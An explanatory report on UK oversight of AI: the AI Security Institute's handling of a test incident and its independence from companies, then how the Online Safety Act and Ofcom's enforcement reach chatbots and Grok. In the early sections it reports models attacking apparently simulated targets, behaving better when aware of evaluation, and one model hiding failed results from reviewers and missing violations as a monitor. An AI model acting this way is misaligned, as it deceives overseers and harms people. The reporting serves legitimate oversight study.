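No regulator approves the Institute's experiments in advance, and after the incident the Institute investigated itself. It reported its mistakes frankly and promised live monitoring and a review of past tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed. But an organisation that investigates itself also chooses which questions to ask, so the Institute said it intended to have METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, carry out a review. It was still working out the review's scope when it published its report, and METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

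The companies have more leverage. OpenAI learned of the incident from the Institute on 3 August, six days after the discovery. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI then said it would examine outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This was a sensible precaution, as was Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests, but a company also has a commercial interest in tests that find fewer problems.

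A parliamentary select committee can question an official body and embarrass it, but it cannot order the body to change its tests, and it may have to wait for answers. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the Institute's two directors, to request an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, and its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The Institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, alongside senior officials. The same day MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and from four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

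Ministers could give such an order, because the Institute is part of their department. In September Narayan described the changes the Institute was making and said it was drawing on the NCSC's advice. Ministerial control is probably the most effective check available, but the same ministers present the Institute as a national success and have little reason to dwell on its mistakes.

The Institute kept studying what had gone wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They advised testers to treat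 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe its surroundings aren't real. This advice matters beyond this incident because a developer could easily excuse bad behaviour by saying that the model thought it was being tested.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The Institute's most visible intervention was a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on Sunday 29 November, the day before he read from it to MPs.

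The argument began with the companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Faisal also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If AI systems take over more of the work, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor it.

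The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They added that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. From this they cautiously concluded that AI could outrun human oversight.

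On the Monday, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and set out principles for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he offered other countries the Institute's expertise and asked companies to be open and responsible. The Institute would publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

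The Institute's letter probably gave Burnham official evidence for a change of position that was already under way, rather than prompting the change. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter arrived. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its year chairing the G20. He also told MPs that people in the industry had been calling for intervention, and that reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks had risen sharply in November. The letter still mattered, because a prime minister who warns of losing control of AI needs a credible source to cite.

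None of this obliged a developer to do anything, even to accept Burnham's offer of independent evaluation by the Institute. The one legislative change he announced, an amendment to the cyber security bill, would only commit the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules.

### Independence from the companies

The Institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it assesses, and critics worry that this makes it reluctant to offend them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Even without a threat from a company, testers who know that access to the next model depends on good relations may soften their wording or leave out a name, and nobody outside would find out.

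The AI Security Institute is also a research partner of Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. The partnership gives its scientists access to systems and colleagues they could not otherwise have, but they would lose that access if the partnership ended.

People also move between government and the industry. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards were in place. Her complaint concerned ARIA, not the Institute, but both draw on the same small group of people who understand frontier AI.

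The argument for the present arrangement is that companies tell a trusted partner things they would not volunteer to an inspector. The joint work of 2025 is good evidence for this, since OpenAI showed the testers unfinished safeguards and Anthropic disclosed known weaknesses. A law could have compelled the companies to produce documents, but it would have been harder to compel engineers to say which part of a safeguard worried them most.

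The Institute's public record suggests that it is willing to criticise AI companies. It named both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July incident. In October, less than two weeks after its access to new American models had resumed, it openly disagreed with Anthropic about why newer Claude models had behaved better when it replayed the July test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disputed whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because improved training would reflect well on the company and a model that behaves well only when watched would be a liability.

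The Institute also criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and its willingness to publish such unfavourable results suggests that it was not trying to please the company. Faisal reports that the Institute found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85 per cent of runs, it suspected that someone was examining it.

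This evidence has some value, but it is biased. The Institute could not have kept quiet about the July incident, because its own test had caused the incident and outsiders had seen the results. The directors' letter criticised the state of safety techniques in general, as some people inside the companies were already doing. The Astra findings are stronger evidence because they concern one company's new product.

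No company is known to have cut off the Institute in retaliation for a finding. The White House caused the interruption in September, and Anthropic's pause in the summer had a genuine security reason. The fear that dependence silences the Institute therefore remains unproven. The candour argument is convincing for faults that a company wants to fix, because the company and the Institute then want the same thing. It is much weaker when the company would rather launch with the fault, and the Institute can then only try to persuade the company, warn ministers or publish.

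## Which AI services the Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom can use its powers only over companies whose services the Act covers. The Act became law almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) finds that the law mainly reflects concerns from before that kind of AI. Its central definitions describe social networks and search engines, so lawyers have to fit chatbots and image generators into them feature by feature.

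### The legal test

A service must first have links with the United Kingdom. Under section 4 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it has them if a significant number of its users are in the UK or if the UK is one of its target markets. The Act doesn't say how many users are "significant", but any popular American chatbot would meet this test. A user-to-user or search service that meets neither condition still qualifies if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Part 3 of the Act limits the duties to the design, operation and use of the service in the UK.

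The service must also be of at least one of three kinds:

- **User-to-user services** (section 3) let one user encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. The service only needs a function that allows this. It does not matter whether anyone has used the function, or how small a part of the service it is.
- **Search services** (sections 3 and 229) are or include a search engine, which must cover more than one website or database. A shop's chatbot that looks things up only in the shop's own catalogue does not count.
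- **Publishers of pornographic content** (sections 79 and 80) are services where the provider itself, rather than a user, publishes or displays pornography, including through software.

A service that fits more than one description has the duties of each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

Those duties fall on the provider. Section 226 of the Act defines the provider as the company that controls who can use a user-to-user service, or that controls the operations of a search engine. If a start-up built a social app on one of OpenAI's models, the start-up would normally be the provider, and OpenAI would have no duties under the Act for that app.

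Schedule 1 exempts some services, including email and text messaging, sites where users can only comment on or rate what the provider publishes, tools that a business provides for its own staff, and most services run by public bodies. The exemption for internal tools probably matters most for AI. For example, a bank's own assistant for employees is exempt even if they can share its answers with each other. Schedule 1 also exempts services that schools provide for teaching, but this exemption does not cover a commercial chatbot that a teacher merely recommends.

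If a user-to-user or search service passes all these stages, its duties concern two types of content. The first is illegal content, which section 59 defines as content that amounts to a relevant offence. Relevant offences include the priority offences listed in the Act, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, and most other offences where the victim is an individual.

The second type is content harmful to children, which matters only if children are likely to use the service. Sections 60 to 62 name some of this content, such as pornography, bullying and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A residual category covers other content that carries a real risk of seriously harming an "appreciable number" of British children. The law firm Bristows notes that Ofcom's possible examples include content about body image and "depressive content".

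Providers have to assess the risk that users will encounter such content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and make the content easy to report. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) also mentions measures from its draft codes, including naming a person accountable for compliance and having well-trained moderators who can quickly take down illegal posts.

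### Content that software generates

Under section 55, content is user-generated if a user generates, uploads or shares it on the service and other users may encounter it there. This includes content made with "software or an automated tool". An image that a user makes with an AI image generator and posts is therefore user-generated content, just as a posted photograph is.

The law firm Winston Taylor points out in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) that the user only has to apply the tool, not control it, and that the rule would therefore seem to cover a user who hires another company's chatbot to post for them. The rule also covers content regardless of where it was made. Ofcom gives the example of a fraudulent deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of a person, which it regulates in the same way as fraudulent material made by hand. This is sensible because the victim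 loses the same money either way and a social network often cannot tell how someone made a post.

The Act's coverage is less clear when a bot posts on its own account. Section 55 treats a bot as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control the bot. Abuse posted on a social network by a stranger's bot is therefore user-generated content. But the network's own bot is not a user, and Winston Taylor concludes that its posts are not user-generated content, so the network may have no duty to act on them. This would be odd, since a network has far more control over its own bot than over a stranger's.

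Ofcom could argue that a person who prompts a social network's own bot is using it as a tool. That argument fits the Grok account on X, which people were using to create and share sexual deepfakes when Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X. The argument is weaker for a bot that posts without a prompt.

Many crimes also require a particular state of mind, and it is unclear whose mind counts when a chatbot writes a threat that nobody asked for. Under section 59, content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor reads this as covering the criminal act and not the mental element. The firm thinks intent would be easier to attribute for a bot that follows fixed rules than for an unpredictable AI model. If the content does not meet the definition of an offence, the service has no duty to act on it as illegal content. This problem does not arise for content harmful to children,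 because that test depends on the effect on the child.

### Five services under the test

**A standalone chatbot.** Suppose a chatbot answers one person at a time using only what its model learned in training. It has millions of UK users, so it has the necessary links to the UK. But users cannot encounter each other's conversations, and the chatbot does not search anything and cannot make pornographic images. The Act therefore does not apply, even if the chatbot's answers are illegal or harmful. For example, Ofcom could not act if it encouraged a teenager to starve herself. Winston Taylor also places the companion app Replika outside the Act, comparing it to a game in which players never meet each other.

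Adding a group chat feature would make the chatbot a user-to-user service, even if nobody used the feature. Letting users share links that open saved conversations on the chatbot's own site would probably have the same effect, because visitors do not have to register to count as users. The duties would still cover only content that other users could encounter, not private conversations.

Ofcom treats **the same chatbot with live web search** as a search service. In its 2024 letter, it gave the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from medical websites and patient forums. The same applies to AI tools that modify an existing search engine's results, which would include the summaries Google puts above its links.

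The Act therefore at least partly covers a large share of everyday AI use. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can all search the web. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that people in the UK visited ChatGPT 1.8 billion times between January and August 2025, almost five times as often as a year earlier. About 30 per cent of UK searches showed an AI summary.

Ofcom's reading faces two difficulties. The first is that a chatbot may send its queries to another company's search engine. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine controlled by someone who does not control the rest of the service. Winston Taylor regards this as an open question that could take some chatbots outside the Act. Ofcom could respond by citing section 226, which describes the operations of a search engine as enabling users to make search requests and generating the responses.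 A chatbot company arguably does both, even if it buys the list of web pages from someone else. But Parliament wrote that description to identify the provider, and a court might not apply it to section 229.

The second difficulty is deciding which chatbot answers count as search results. Section 57 defines these as content that the search engine presents in response to a user's search request. Rei-Anderson doubts that this covers searches the chatbot decides to make on the user's behalf, and thinks the duties do not extend to what the model itself writes. Winston Taylor replies in effect that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's material. This broader reading seems better where the chatbot has summarised pages it just found, since section 57 allows people to search "by any means", including speech. The broader reading is much harder to apply to answers the model produces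 without searching. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's view that images and videos a chatbot makes without searching the internet are "not generally in scope".

The Act may therefore cover only part of a conversation. If a girl asks a chatbot how to lose weight fast and it summarises three websites, the answer is probably search content. If she then asks for a daily meal plan and the chatbot writes one without searching, the plan is probably not search content.

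On sites such as Character.AI, users can describe a real or fictional person, add a picture, and publish the resulting chatbot for others to talk to. These sites are user-to-user services because users encounter something another user has made. Winston Taylor reaches the same conclusion about Girlfriend GPT, whose users can share characters.

In its 2024 letter, Ofcom went further and treated everything such a character writes as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this, because section 55 requires that another user may encounter the content, and only one person sees the replies in a private chat. Ofcom's best argument is that the chat has two users: the character's creator, who has applied a tool, and the person talking to the character, who encounters the output. However, the site's own model writes each reply, and the person chatting prompts it.

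Ofcom's view is strong for the character's name, picture and description. Its view of the replies is arguable when a user talks to a character someone else made, but weak when the user made the character and kept it private.

A social network with a built-in image generator is a user-to-user service, and an image becomes user-generated content once someone posts it. If the image is illegal, such as a sexual image of a child, the network has the same duties as for any other illegal post. An unshared image that no other user can encounter does not meet the definition of user-generated content in section 55, even though the network's own software made it. Winston Taylor suggests that the network may still have to consider the generator in its risk assessment, because users could post what they make. Ofcom can then ask what the network has done about that risk, but it has stronger powers over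 the sharing of images than over their creation.

**A generator of pornographic images** can be covered even if its users share nothing. Under section 79, a service displays pornographic content even if software generates it in response to a prompt and only the person who wrote the prompt can see it, however briefly. This is the Act's clearest provision on generative AI, and it shows that Parliament could write rules for one-to-one use when it chose to.

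The provision also excludes pornography that consists only of text, so a chatbot that writes explicit stories can remain outside the Act. Section 81 mainly requires providers to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks, which means more than asking users to state their age. Providers must also keep a record of their methods and publish a summary. This part of the Act does not require them to prevent their generators from making illegal images of adults or children, although making such images may be a crime under other laws.

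Ofcom has applied the duty to AI services. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* mentions a fine for a "nudification" site, which alters photographs to make people appear naked. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports an investigation of a companion chatbot with at least 100,000 monthly UK users.

A general-purpose chatbot can avoid the duty by not producing such images. Under Ofcom guidance, safeguards such as keyword blockers can take a service outside these rules, according to lawyers at Covington on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech. This gives companies a useful incentive to install filters, but it doesn't settle what happens when users regularly get around them.

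### How Ofcom's reading developed

Ofcom wrote its open letter in November 2024 after two distressing cases. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also created "virtual clones" of two dead British children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The letter listed the kinds of AI service the Act covered and urged their providers to prepare. The law firm Wiggin read the letter very broadly, writing in *Generative AI and chatbots* that it left "no room for doubt" that generative AI and chatbot tools were within the Act.

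A year later Ofcom sounded more cautious. *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Mark Bunting, a senior official, called Ofcom's approach "case by case", and that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area. On 3 December the technology secretary told Parliament that the government was exploring how chatbots interacted with the Act, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

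Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (18 December 2025) states that a chatbot is not regulated under the Online Safety Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to more AI services.

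Rei-Anderson rightly describes the 2024 letter as notably more expansive in tone than Ofcom's later statements, but the legal tests hardly changed. In 2024 Ofcom described the chatbots that were covered, and in 2025 it added a description of those that were not. A careful reader of the letter could have noticed that its list left out chatbots with no sharing, search or pornography, so Wiggin's summary was overstated.

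The 2025 explainer does not repeat the letter's boldest claim, that everything a user-made character writes is user-generated content. But Ofcom has not withdrawn the claim, and still refers readers to the letter for more detail.

Whether the Online Safety Act covers an AI service depends on the service's features, so coverage has to be judged case by case. This is little help to a company that adds or removes those features every few weeks.

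### What the Act leaves out of covered services

A service covered by the Act can still do considerable harm without breaching it. The clearest gap is legal content that harms adults. A chatbot with web search might give an adult false medical advice, agree with their delusions or encourage them to stop seeing their friends. Unless the content amounts to an offence, the Act's safety duties generally do not require the provider to address it.

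The gap is deliberate. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest platforms address some legal content that was harmful to adults, but the government removed those clauses in late 2022 after objections that they threatened free speech. The Act's remaining duties on such content mainly require the largest social networks to give adults more control over whether they see some of it. The free speech argument is reasonable for posts, because removing a legal post silences its author. It is less convincing for a chatbot's advice, which has no human author, though users also have an interest in receiving information.

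Section 59 also excludes offences that concern the performance of a service by someone unqualified to perform it, unless they are on the priority list. This exclusion could matter for chatbots that present themselves as doctors or therapists.

The duties that do apply were designed for other products. Winston Taylor thinks takedown systems and complaints procedures are almost certainly not enough for chatbots. Moderators can remove a harmful post before more people see it, but a chatbot's answer has usually reached its only reader by the time anyone complains.

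Risk assessments must take account of a service's "algorithms". Rei-Anderson counts 22 uses of the word in the Act but finds no definition. The term might include the language model behind a chatbot. But the Act also refers to how easily content is "disseminated", which suggests to him that Parliament was thinking of the systems that choose what people see on social media.

Even the broader meaning would not make Ofcom a regulator of AI models. A provider would have to consider how its model might expose UK users to illegal or harmful content, and reassess the risks before significantly changing the service, which could include switching to a new model. It would not have to tell Ofcom that it was training a model, let outsiders test the model before release, or find out whether the model could help someone write malicious software or make a weapon. A developer that only sells access to its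 model to other businesses may have no duties under the Act.

### Children's use of chatbots

Children in the UK use AI chatbots more than adults do, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for that figure as 11 to 17 and the figure for adults as 64 per cent. It also reports that 35 per cent of the children who used chatbots did so every day.

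Of the children who used chatbots, 53 per cent had used them for schoolwork or homework and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to. Those who had used them for company or someone to talk to made up about 7 per cent of all the children in the survey who used the internet.

These figures don't show how many children use chatbots outside the Act, because whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on its features. They also don't measure harm. Children of the Digital Age points out that a child can enjoy talking to a fictional character without becoming attached to it. Another child may ask a chatbot for serious advice without thinking of it as company.

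But they do suggest that the Act draws the line in an awkward place. It gives some protection to a child who uses a chatbot with web search for homework, but none to a child who confides in a standalone companion app, unless the app produces pornographic images, video or audio. Yet conversations with a companion app are more likely to become intimate.

The same article describes an Ofcom discussion paper on AI companions, which considers how harm may develop over many conversations rather than from any one message. The Act can allow for this because section 234 includes the cumulative harm of encountering content repeatedly. Ofcom can take such harm into account on a service that the Act covers, but not on a standalone chatbot.

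## How Ofcom investigates and punishes, and the case of Grok

For services that the Act covers, Ofcom can demand information that the Institute can only ask for, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But its procedure usually takes months, and most of the companies it has fined have not paid. In January 2026 it began investigating X over sexual images that people were making with Grok. Nine months later it had not even reached a provisional decision.

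### Risk assessments and codes of practice

Providers have to check their own services first. Section 9 of the Act requires a user-to-user service to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, and section 11 requires it to assess the risks to children if children are likely to use the service. The provider must repeat these assessments before it makes any significant change. A social network that adds an image generator without doing so has probably broken the law, even if nobody misuses the generator.

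Sections 10 and 12 then require the provider to take proportionate measures against the risks it has found. Ofcom recommends specific measures in codes of practice issued under section 41, and a provider that adopts them counts as complying (section 49). A provider can take different measures, but it must record how they meet the duty.

Providers only have to give Ofcom a risk assessment if it formally asks for one, as the regulator explained in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) about X. In 2025, Ofcom reviewed 104 assessments and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about theirs. It found that Snapchat's first revision still did not reflect how likely illegal content was to appear on the platform. After Ofcom warned that it was considering enforcement action, Snapchat reassessed every type of harm and changed its risk ratings throughout.

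This is probably the quickest way for Ofcom to change what a large company does, because it needs neither a fine nor a court. But outsiders can't check the result. Ofcom refused to give platforms' child-risk assessments even to Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England. *UK’s Ofcom faces info demand; Children’s Commissioner criticizes impact of OSA* (Howse, 2026) reports that she planned to use her own statutory powers to get them.

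### Powers to demand information

Under section 100, Ofcom can send an information notice demanding whatever it needs for its online safety work. The recipient may have to produce documents, generate new data, or let Ofcom's staff watch remotely while its algorithms run. Ofcom can therefore see how an AI feature works on a service the Act covers, but only for its duties under the Act. For example, it could demand to know how a social network's image generator handles requests for child abuse material, but not whether the underlying model could help someone break into a bank.

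If the answers are inadequate, Ofcom can interview the company's staff under section 106. Under section 104, it can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the provider must pay. Section 107 and Schedule 12 allow its inspectors to enter a provider's business premises in the United Kingdom and allow Ofcom to order an audit of the provider's systems. The skilled-person report looks the most useful of these powers for AI, since a specialist could spend weeks on a system that Ofcom's staff do not know well. The right of entry is less useful when the engineers and computers are in California.

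### From provisional notice to fine

The case of Undress.cc, a nudification site, shows the whole formal procedure. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the regulator opened the case on 9 May 2025 because the site seemed to lack the age checks that section 81 requires of pornography publishers. Ofcom sent the site's owner, Itai Tech, an information notice on 24 June. The company did not reply, so Ofcom began investigating that failure as a separate breach of section 102(8).

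On 17 September Ofcom issued Itai Tech a provisional notice of contravention under section 130, setting out the evidence and the action Ofcom proposed to take. The company had 20 working days to respond, and it then supplied the missing information. On 20 November Ofcom issued its final decision (a "confirmation decision" in the Act) under section 132. It fined the company £50,000 over the age checks and £5,000 over the information notice. Itai Tech blocked visitors from the UK and paid the fines.

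Ofcom's procedure against Itai Tech, a small company, took just over six months. Ofcom fined the company for failing to keep children out and for ignoring a letter, not for the site's main purpose of undressing people in photographs.

In a final decision, Ofcom can also order a provider to take particular steps (section 133) and add a daily penalty until the provider complies. When Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million over age checks, it added daily penalties for up to 100 days. It charged AVS a further £300 a day, for up to 60 days, for ignoring an information notice.

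Schedule 13 sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 per cent of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage therefore matters only for providers with revenue above £180 million. A small companion app with revenue of £2 million a year would face a maximum fine of £18 million, or nine years' revenue. For a social network with revenue of £5 billion, the maximum would be £500 million.

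Ofcom has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company would not normally face anything close to £18 million. For large companies, the size of a fine depends heavily on which revenue qualifies. Qualifying revenue covers worldwide income from the regulated service, so what OpenAI earns by selling its models to other businesses probably would not count towards a fine over ChatGPT. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) reports that Ofcom's regulations defining qualifying revenue are being challenged in court.

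### When managers commit a crime

Managers can commit offences under the Act, but not simply because their service had illegal content. One set of offences concerns information. Under section 103, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information notice. If the company then commits an offence by not complying, the named manager also commits one under section 110, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious information offences, such as destroying evidence or knowingly giving false answers, carry up to two years in prison.

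A provider also commits a crime under section 138 if Ofcom orders it, in a final decision, to take certain steps to protect children or deal with child sexual abuse material, and it fails to take them without a reasonable excuse. Its directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to the failure or allowed it through neglect.

An executive whose image generator produced illegal pictures of children would therefore commit no offence under section 138 until Ofcom had investigated, ordered a remedy and found that the company had ignored it. Other criminal laws might apply sooner. When a peer asked in March 2026 how many companies had been prosecuted under the Act, the minister Baroness Lloyd's written answer, *Online Safety Act 2023*, listed investigations and fines but no prosecutions.

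### Court orders

Ofcom needs a court order to have a website blocked. Under section 144, it can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and similar businesses to stop serving a provider. Under section 146, a court can order internet providers, among others, to cut off access to the service in the UK. Sections 145 and 147 allow interim versions of these orders. Ofcom calls all of these "business disruption measures".

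The court must be satisfied that an order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on free expression. That concern is serious for X, where a block would cut off a great deal of lawful speech, but much less so for a site that only makes fake nudes. Even so, Ofcom does not appear to have obtained an order against anyone yet.

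### The enforcement record

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth over £7 million on 11 providers. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, gave these figures in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Itai Tech paid £55,000 of that, which leaves £80,000 from the other provider.

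The gap between fines imposed and fines paid has been widening. In March, Lloyd counted eight fines worth £2 million and found that one provider had paid. Over the next seven months, the total fined grew by about £5 million, while payments grew by £80,000. Some companies were still within their deadlines in March, and one was appealing, so the figures slightly exaggerate how many were refusing to pay.

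Ofcom was slow to disclose this. In March, Antoniou complained in *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (2026) that the regulator published its fines but would not reveal whether anyone had paid them. In August, Ofcom refused a request for the total it had recovered from overseas providers, saying that the law protects information about particular businesses (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Griffiths gave the Lords committee a total for all providers. Such a total reveals little about any one business, so the earlier refusal looks overcautious.

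Unpaid fines can still change what companies do. AVS missed the deadline for paying its fine, but after being fined it introduced age checks on all 18 of the websites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. In September 2026 Ofcom fined another pornography provider £730,000, and its site also introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom also says its enforcement persuaded services where people had shared child abuse images to adopt hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images.

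Ofcom had opened investigations into 94 sites and apps by mid-January 2026. Most of the early cases concerned small services, but it has since turned to larger companies too. In September, Ofcom (2026) began investigating Aylo, which runs Pornhub, and in October it opened a case on whether Meta had assessed risks properly (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). Money does not seem to be Ofcom's main constraint. According to Parallel Parliament, the government told MPs in April that Ofcom expected to spend £92 million, more than the Institute's annual budget, on online safety in 2025/26.

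### Cases against AI services

Apart from X, the AI services Ofcom is known to have investigated attracted its attention because of pornography. It opened a case against Pornhaven.ai on 30 July 2025, five days after new age-check duties took effect. The site soon blocked UK visitors. Ofcom closed the case the following March because it no longer considered it a priority, and did not decide whether the owner had broken the law (Ofcom's *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance* (2025)).

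Joi.com, which offers AI companion characters, is a much bigger service, with nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, up to 300,000 of them in the UK. Ofcom began investigating the site's owner, Novi, on 15 January 2026. According to its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), Ofcom suspected that the site lacked effective age checks and that Novi had not kept the written record that section 36 requires of whether children were likely to use the service. The case was still open in June, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

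Age checks would keep many children off Joi.com, but this investigation will not produce a ruling on the safety of AI companions. The case does not cover whether a companion character can make an adult dependent on it, or what it might say to someone who is suicidal.

Ofcom also has a wider programme on intimate images. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). It contacted 25 adult and messaging services that it considered high-risk. Several began adopting StopNCII, a hash-matching system for intimate images, and several others blocked UK users, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom then opened its first investigations under the programme. Hash matching works well against copies of a picture that a victim has already reported, but it can't recognise a newly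 generated fake, so it only partly addresses the problem of AI images.

### Companies with no British presence

Most of the services in Ofcom's early cases were based abroad. Nine of the providers it had fined by the end of June 2026 were based outside the UK or did not say where they were. AVS used an address in Belize that many other companies appear to use, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million*, which cites the BBC.

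If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs. If it has none, Griffiths explains that Ofcom may need help from foreign police and private investigators to find out whom to pursue, because some providers have deliberately registered in places where companies disclose little about themselves. Ofcom then has to persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment, and courts in many countries are reluctant to collect another state's penalties.

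Some companies reject British jurisdiction. The American message board 4chan argued that UK law does not apply to a platform based in the United States. It ignored two information notices, so Ofcom issued a *Provisional Decision* (2025) against it that August. Ofcom fined it again in 2026, as RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* describes. The Act does apply to foreign services with enough links to the UK, but it is difficult to enforce against a company with no assets in Britain for Ofcom to seize.

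Court orders were supposed to deal with such companies, because British banks and internet providers have to obey a British court. The first service that Ofcom investigated under the Act, a suicide forum reportedly linked with more than 130 deaths in the UK, exposed a weakness in these orders. In May 2026 Ofcom announced that it was preparing to ask for a court order against the forum, which it had fined £950,000. The forum then blocked most UK visitors. In July Ofcom said it had exhausted its legal options because it could no longer show a continuing breach, and campaigners condemned the decision (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*).

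Griffiths suggested several changes to the law. Ofcom wants to be able to seek an order against a site that has withdrawn from the UK but could easily return, and against a provider whose only remaining fault is an unpaid fine. It also wants a lower threshold for interim orders and a clear rule that an order can extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing. The proposal on unpaid fines would probably help most, because a foreign company that has started complying can currently ignore a fine without risking its British income.

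Blocking UK visitors is a reasonable outcome when the harm comes from seeing the content, as when children see pornography. It works badly for nudification sites, because the block does not protect a British woman if the person who uploads her photograph lives abroad or uses software that hides his location.

### Grok on X

X offers Grok through an account on its social network, and Grok's developer, xAI, offers it separately through its own app and website. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using the Grok account on X to undress real people in photographs and to produce sexualised images of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting its UK users (Ofcom, 2026). X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

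The investigation covered the duties to assess risks, prevent and remove illegal content, protect children and consider privacy. In late January, Ofcom officials said that the main issue was whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image-editing features (Figueiredo (2026), in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). This focus was sensible because Ofcom can prove that a company skipped an assessment, or did it badly, without proving that any particular image was criminal.

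On 15 January X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, and sent X legally binding demands for information the following week. In February and March Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

On 3 February, Ofcom explained that the Act did not let it investigate xAI for the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange. Ofcom could investigate only the spread of such images on X, although the same model could make them on either service.

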